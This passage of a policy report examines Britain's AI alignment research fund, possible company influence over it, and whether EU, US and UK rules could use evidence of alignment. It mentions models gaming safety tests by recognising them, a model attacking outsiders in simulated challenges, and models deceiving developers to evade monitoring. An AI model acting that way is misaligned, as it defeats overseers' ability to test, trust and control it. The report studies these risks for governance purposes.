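The fund has some safeguards. AISI researchers who helped applicants do not sit on the final panel, which protects against favouritism but not against pressure from a company. OpenAI says its money does not influence selection, which is easier to believe because it joined late and paid for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner in the fund, helps to administer OpenAI's grant.

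However, OpenAI can speak only for itself. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start, and AISI has not said in its announcements whether either scored any applications. AISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing which funders scored each winning proposal.

The results so far don't suggest that the companies have steered the fund towards research that flatters them. Baines and colleagues, whose work the fund supports, found that 164 training examples could largely undo what a model had learned from documents about good behaviour. The ELLIS Institute's project could show that some models pass safety tests because they recognise the tests. Either result would be awkward for a company that relied on such documents or tests. But outsiders cannot see the rejected proposals, where a company's influence would be most likely to show.

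The companies may also have a motive that suits the public. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A company that fears its own researchers have missed something has good reason to pay outside teams to check, provided it can accept what they find.

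AISI depends on these companies for much more than £5.6m. They decide, though not always alone, whether it can test their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic promised a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models, compared with £100m from the Treasury. A government that relies on companies for access and computing may hesitate to fund a test that could embarrass them, even if no company asks it not to.

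Resolution faces a similar problem. It expects that much of the next wave of philanthropic money may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public. Even if those donors never interfered, their wealth would depend on the companies that Resolution wants to be free to criticise.

### What can be traced to the fund?

The most direct response to the funding is that more than 800 teams applied for it. This shows that many researchers will consider working on alignment if somebody pays them, though filling in a short form is weak evidence of commitment.

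The fund also paid people from other disciplines to work on alignment. They include John Duchi, whom Stanford MS&E describes as an associate professor of statistics and electrical engineering, and the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose first paper for the project has appeared. Some winners had already begun related work. Eva Silverstein, for example, had helped to develop an optimiser and is using her grant to test it at a larger scale.

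AISI has not said how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment, or what they would have done without the money. It could find out fairly cheaply by following the 41 shortlisted teams that did not win. If 30 of them did their projects anyway, the grants changed little, but if only five did, the grants probably made a large difference. The comparison would be imperfect because the winners presumably had better proposals, but all 101 teams had passed the same first review.

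New institutes are harder to attribute to the grants. Resolution's founders say that earlier joint work by AISI's alignment team and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. AISI's own research therefore helped create Resolution, but this does not show that the grants did.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's advisers, has co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Massachusetts with fellow cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and a safety researcher who left OpenAI. RESI wants to define safety properties in advance and design systems with guarantees that people can analyse before release. Its model is cryptography, where researchers moved from patching broken codes one by one to proving what a code could withstand. Goldwasser's role in both organisations links them, but it does not show that the fund led her to start the institute.

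RESI also points out that safety concerns already delay the release of leading models, and it expects more capable models to face stricter requirements. Developers would then have a reason to adopt designs that offer more assurance without making the model less useful. The company with the £2m test faces the same bet, which depends on future restrictions whether or not there are grants.

Other people are also recruiting for the field. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, and is organised by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own. Most of its sections end with at least one open problem that requires no experience of AI safety. AISI organised its research agenda in much the same way a year earlier. Levine may have had that agenda in mind, but worry about AI is enough to explain the invitation.

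The Alignment Project opened with £15m, and new partners later gave £12m directly to it, or 80p for every pound it started with. OpenAI said it chose AISI partly because AISI had a large pool of reviewed proposals and a working process for making grants, so the original backers' money probably helped to attract more. Some of the £12m might have gone to other alignment research if the fund had not existed.

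Resolution's founders attribute their ambitions to a growing supply of philanthropic money and to AI models that can now help with mathematical research. They do not credit the £27m fund they ran with Coefficient's $160m grant, though running it may have helped their reputation. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the grant to other alignment researchers, which could give some of AISI's unsuccessful applicants another chance.

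### Should AISI be a research funder at all?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it should not. They regard AISI's technical staff as its most important asset and worry about overstretching them. The first round used a lot of staff time, since 101 shortlisted teams each had about four weeks of help from an AISI researcher.

They would rather have AISI help create customers for firms that check AI systems. AISI would help set the standard for checking AI systems used in critical national infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service would certify firms that met it. The government could then buy from those firms, and private companies would have a reason to trust them. Only ministers can give AISI the wider mandate it would need for this. Britain has also announced an £11m fund for new ways of checking AI systems.

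A standing commitment to buy certified tests would be a stronger signal than a grant for the company with the £2m test, because it would raise the chance of having a customer as opposed to reducing what the company stands to lose. But nobody can yet write a standard for what counts as a working alignment test. For now, certified firms could offer security checks and measurements of what models can do, and alignment research would still need grants.

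Those grants do not all have to come from the state. In 2025 the British fund was among the largest sources of money for independent alignment research, but a year later one philanthropic grant was several times its size. Public money for theorists who could get a job at Resolution now adds less than it did. It may add more for early-career researchers, because Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need much training, and universities already train them.

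A government, unlike a philanthropist, can also promise to use the results. The Alignment Project asked applicants to consider what regulators might need but did not tell them what that was. In another round, AISI could send a clearer signal at almost no extra cost by naming a few claims about AI systems that it wants evidence for and the error rate it would tolerate for each. Investors would then know what to build, though they would still have to guess whether a law would follow.

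## Is any regulator ready to use evidence of alignment?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to order the most capable AI models off the market, and the code that spells out its rules calls for developers to consider misalignment. California requires developers to report some kinds of deception by their models. But neither requires models to pass a test of alignment. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Britain has no law of this kind.

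### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and reduce the risks. The article does not mention alignment, but the Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers.

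The detail is in a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will assess and manage risks. The code's safety and security chapter lists "misalignment with human intent" among the tendencies to consider, and loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also try to prevent models from deceiving their testers, and send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why they think its risks are acceptable.

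The EU AI Act comes closer than any other law in force to requiring evidence of alignment, but each developer sets its own standard. Under the Act's code of practice, developers must define their risk levels by what a model can do, and may also include what it tends to do. A developer with a weak enough model could therefore meet much of the code with capability evaluations. Developers also decide whether the risks are acceptable, and can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

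The Commission can now check that decision afterwards. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike AISI, it can fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

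These powers suit evidence of misalignment better than evidence of alignment. Mythos 5 frequently attacked outsiders in AISI's simulated challenges, and a result like that might support a serious concern. A developer whose model did well in the same challenges would gain little from the result, because the developer could have sold the model anyway.

Alignment research can affect what the law requires, because the meaning of "state of the art" changes as methods improve. The ELLIS Institute plans to develop tools for studying test awareness. If they work and other testers adopt them, the Commission could expect developers to use them too, without any change to the Act.

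### Two state laws and the frameworks they rely on

A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the framework has to deal with misalignment in some form. The developer decides what evidence to use. The state can fine a developer up to $1m for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

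A company's safety framework is hard to violate if it is vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. On loss of control, companies typically described open research directions instead of precautions. Many said only that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development.

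These scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so the frameworks may have improved. Companies could also have avoided much of the weakness without any new science. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

California's law also requires developers to report serious incidents, and this requirement deals more specifically with alignment. Most incidents count only if somebody has been hurt or property lost. But a developer must also report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act is similar. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that a federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, left this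 kind of deception out of its definition of an incident. The draft would have required developers to obtain a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

California's deception clause does not cover tests designed to elicit the behaviour. If a model had sabotaged safety research in AISI's simulated company, the clause would not have required the developer to report it, although the same act during real work could have qualified. The exception is reasonable because developers might stop looking for deception if every discovery counted as an incident, but it also means the state could miss the best early evidence.

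Neither state law lets officials decide whether a model may be released. California may go further. In November 2026 it published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme, and would let the government block dangerous models.

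| Proposal | Who would test | What release would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent verification organisations | no binding federal safety standard, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | government approval beforehand |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | government safety standards; the commerce secretary could block a model |

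The FRONTIER Act began as the core of the June draft. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", because it mostly requires developers to disclose information. In the July 2026 version, which its sponsor has since revised, verifiers would examine a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) states the aim as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Developers would also have to report safety incidents. The maximum penalty would be $1m per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

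The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Maloy says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. In November, the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text.

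Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow twelvefold in that time. A standard based on today's models could be out of date before anyone had to meet it. But the delay would also give the regulator time to find better tests.

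The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Bureau of AI objects that such powers assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe.

### What would approval rest on?

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that bars developers from releasing a model without approval. Independent verification organisations would provide the evidence. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

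Hashim and colleagues mention no alignment test that the verifiers would have to run. A verifier using the best public method might put a new model through AISI's 100 simulated cyber challenges. Even a clean record, like Opus 5.5's, might only mean that the model had recognised the test. The verifier would have to report that uncertainty, and an official would still have to approve or refuse the model.

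The value of an approval depends on how accurate the test behind it is. Suppose that one in ten models submitted is dangerously misaligned, and that verifiers pass every good model and half of the bad ones. Of every 100 models, 95 would pass, and five of those would be dangerous. The chance that a model is dangerous would be one in ten before testing and one in 19 after approval. Nobody knows the real figures, and a regulator would need at least a rough estimate of them before it could tell the public what approval meant.

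Officials have already made such decisions without a licensing law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it widely after the Trump administration gave permission in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this made government approval a formal practice. The episode offers little guidance for designing a test, because developers learned that officials could delay a model but not what evidence of alignment would have persuaded them to approve it sooner.

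### Advice without powers in Britain

AISI has no statutory powers and seems unlikely to gain any soon. The government has not produced the law it promised in 2024 for the developers of the most powerful models, and its business secretary has rejected compulsory testing.

Andy Burnham's government also has an AI Taskforce, whose security adviser, Jade Leung, is also AISI's vice-chair. She took up both roles in September 2026, when she gave up her full-time jobs as the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Through her, AISI's findings can reach people close to the prime minister. But the announcement describes her work as strategic advice and doesn't mention either body having power over AI models.

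### Has any rule adopted a publicly funded method?

No official text appears to name a method from publicly funded alignment research. The AI Act, its code of practice and California's law all predate February 2026, when the Alignment Project announced its winners, so they could not have named the winners' results. They could have named older ideas such as debate, but they do not, and neither does New York's law. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the federal proposals mentions no such method, and neither does the statement by the SAFE AI Act's sponsors.

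The same texts and the Cabinet Office's announcement show no formal channel from AISI to a body that can refuse a model. At present, AISI's findings can influence a refusal only if such a body chooses to use them. The Commission could read AISI's published work or appoint experts who know it. A stronger link might develop through the American centre CAISI, which already runs joint evaluations with AISI and would gain power over developers under the SAFE AI Act.

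### What independent assessors would need

Two of the three federal proposals depend on outside verifiers, and a White House group called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what external auditors would need to do the job well.

Auditors would need to see much more than the finished model. Brundage and colleagues list its internal workings, the training process, the company's use of computing power, records of its decisions and interviews with staff. Some of this is too sensitive to leave the company's premises, so part of an audit team might read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors should also choose their own measures rather than just confirm that the company ran the tests it picked.

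Auditors would also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Companies often pay their own auditors, which gives them a reason to be lenient. In the example above, a dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If its developer can try three auditors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. About one approved model in 11 would then be dangerous, hardly better than the one in ten before testing. Brundage and colleagues would require standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

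An audit's findings would also need to expire, because a developer can change a model or the software around it within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between full audits.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. It recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. Level 2, its near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to have more access and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

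The model itself could still deceive an auditor. Even with unlimited access to a perfectly honest company, the auditor would not know whether Opus 5.5 behaved well because it had recognised the test. Brundage and colleagues include systems that pursue the wrong goal among the risks auditors should cover, and they want audit criteria protected against gaming, but auditors still lack a method for detecting this kind of deception. The paper asks governments, among others, to fund research that would make the two highest levels possible, and alignment grants could usefully support part of that work.

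### Should rules or methods come first?

People who want rules first argue that companies will not wait for outsiders to invent a test that could stop a launch. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in writing to Senate leaders. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by government, and for compulsory independent audits, because companies decide how much to reveal when openness is voluntary. A law would create paying customers for tests and give testers access to the models they need to develop those tests.

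A law can also set out to produce the missing knowledge. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* proposed a federal testing programme to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers on similar grounds. Its reason for not just having Congress pay CAISI to run the tests is that "the tests don't exist yet". Presumably the hope is that firms competing for this work would invent them.

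Others fear that rules will arrive before anyone can satisfy them. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". Its main warning was that Congress might pass the quick parts first, especially the part overriding state laws, and leave a gap until the slow parts were ready. The three current proposals avoid that danger because none would override stronger state laws, but they still need the missing methods.

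A rule without a method can also turn into paperwork. California risks this because it now enforces frameworks of the kind that Stelling and colleagues scored, which companies wrote largely in their own terms. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

The American medicines regulator, the FDA, had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Rost rates its accountability as strong because it can demand evidence and take a product off the market. Most of the devices do one narrow job, such as reading scans, and reviewers can measure how well they do it. None used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The FDA's power to refuse products had not by itself produced a way to approve such systems, perhaps partly because few companies had applied.

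Much of the dispute disappears once rules that require evidence of alignment are separated from rules that don't. A regulator can demand access, incident reports and honest records now, because none of these depends on knowing whether a model is aligned. A licence that depends on alignment has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be. If the regulator must approve the model in that case, developers have little reason to pay for better evidence. If it must refuse, the rule bans the most capable models until someone can produce conclusive evidence.

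A regulator could also approve a model with restrictions. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and inspectors could check compliance without knowing what the model would do unobserved. A regulator could also limit which tools an agent may use, or block its access to the open internet. Developers would want those limits lifted, and if the regulator lifted them only for convincing evidence of alignment, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for that evidence.
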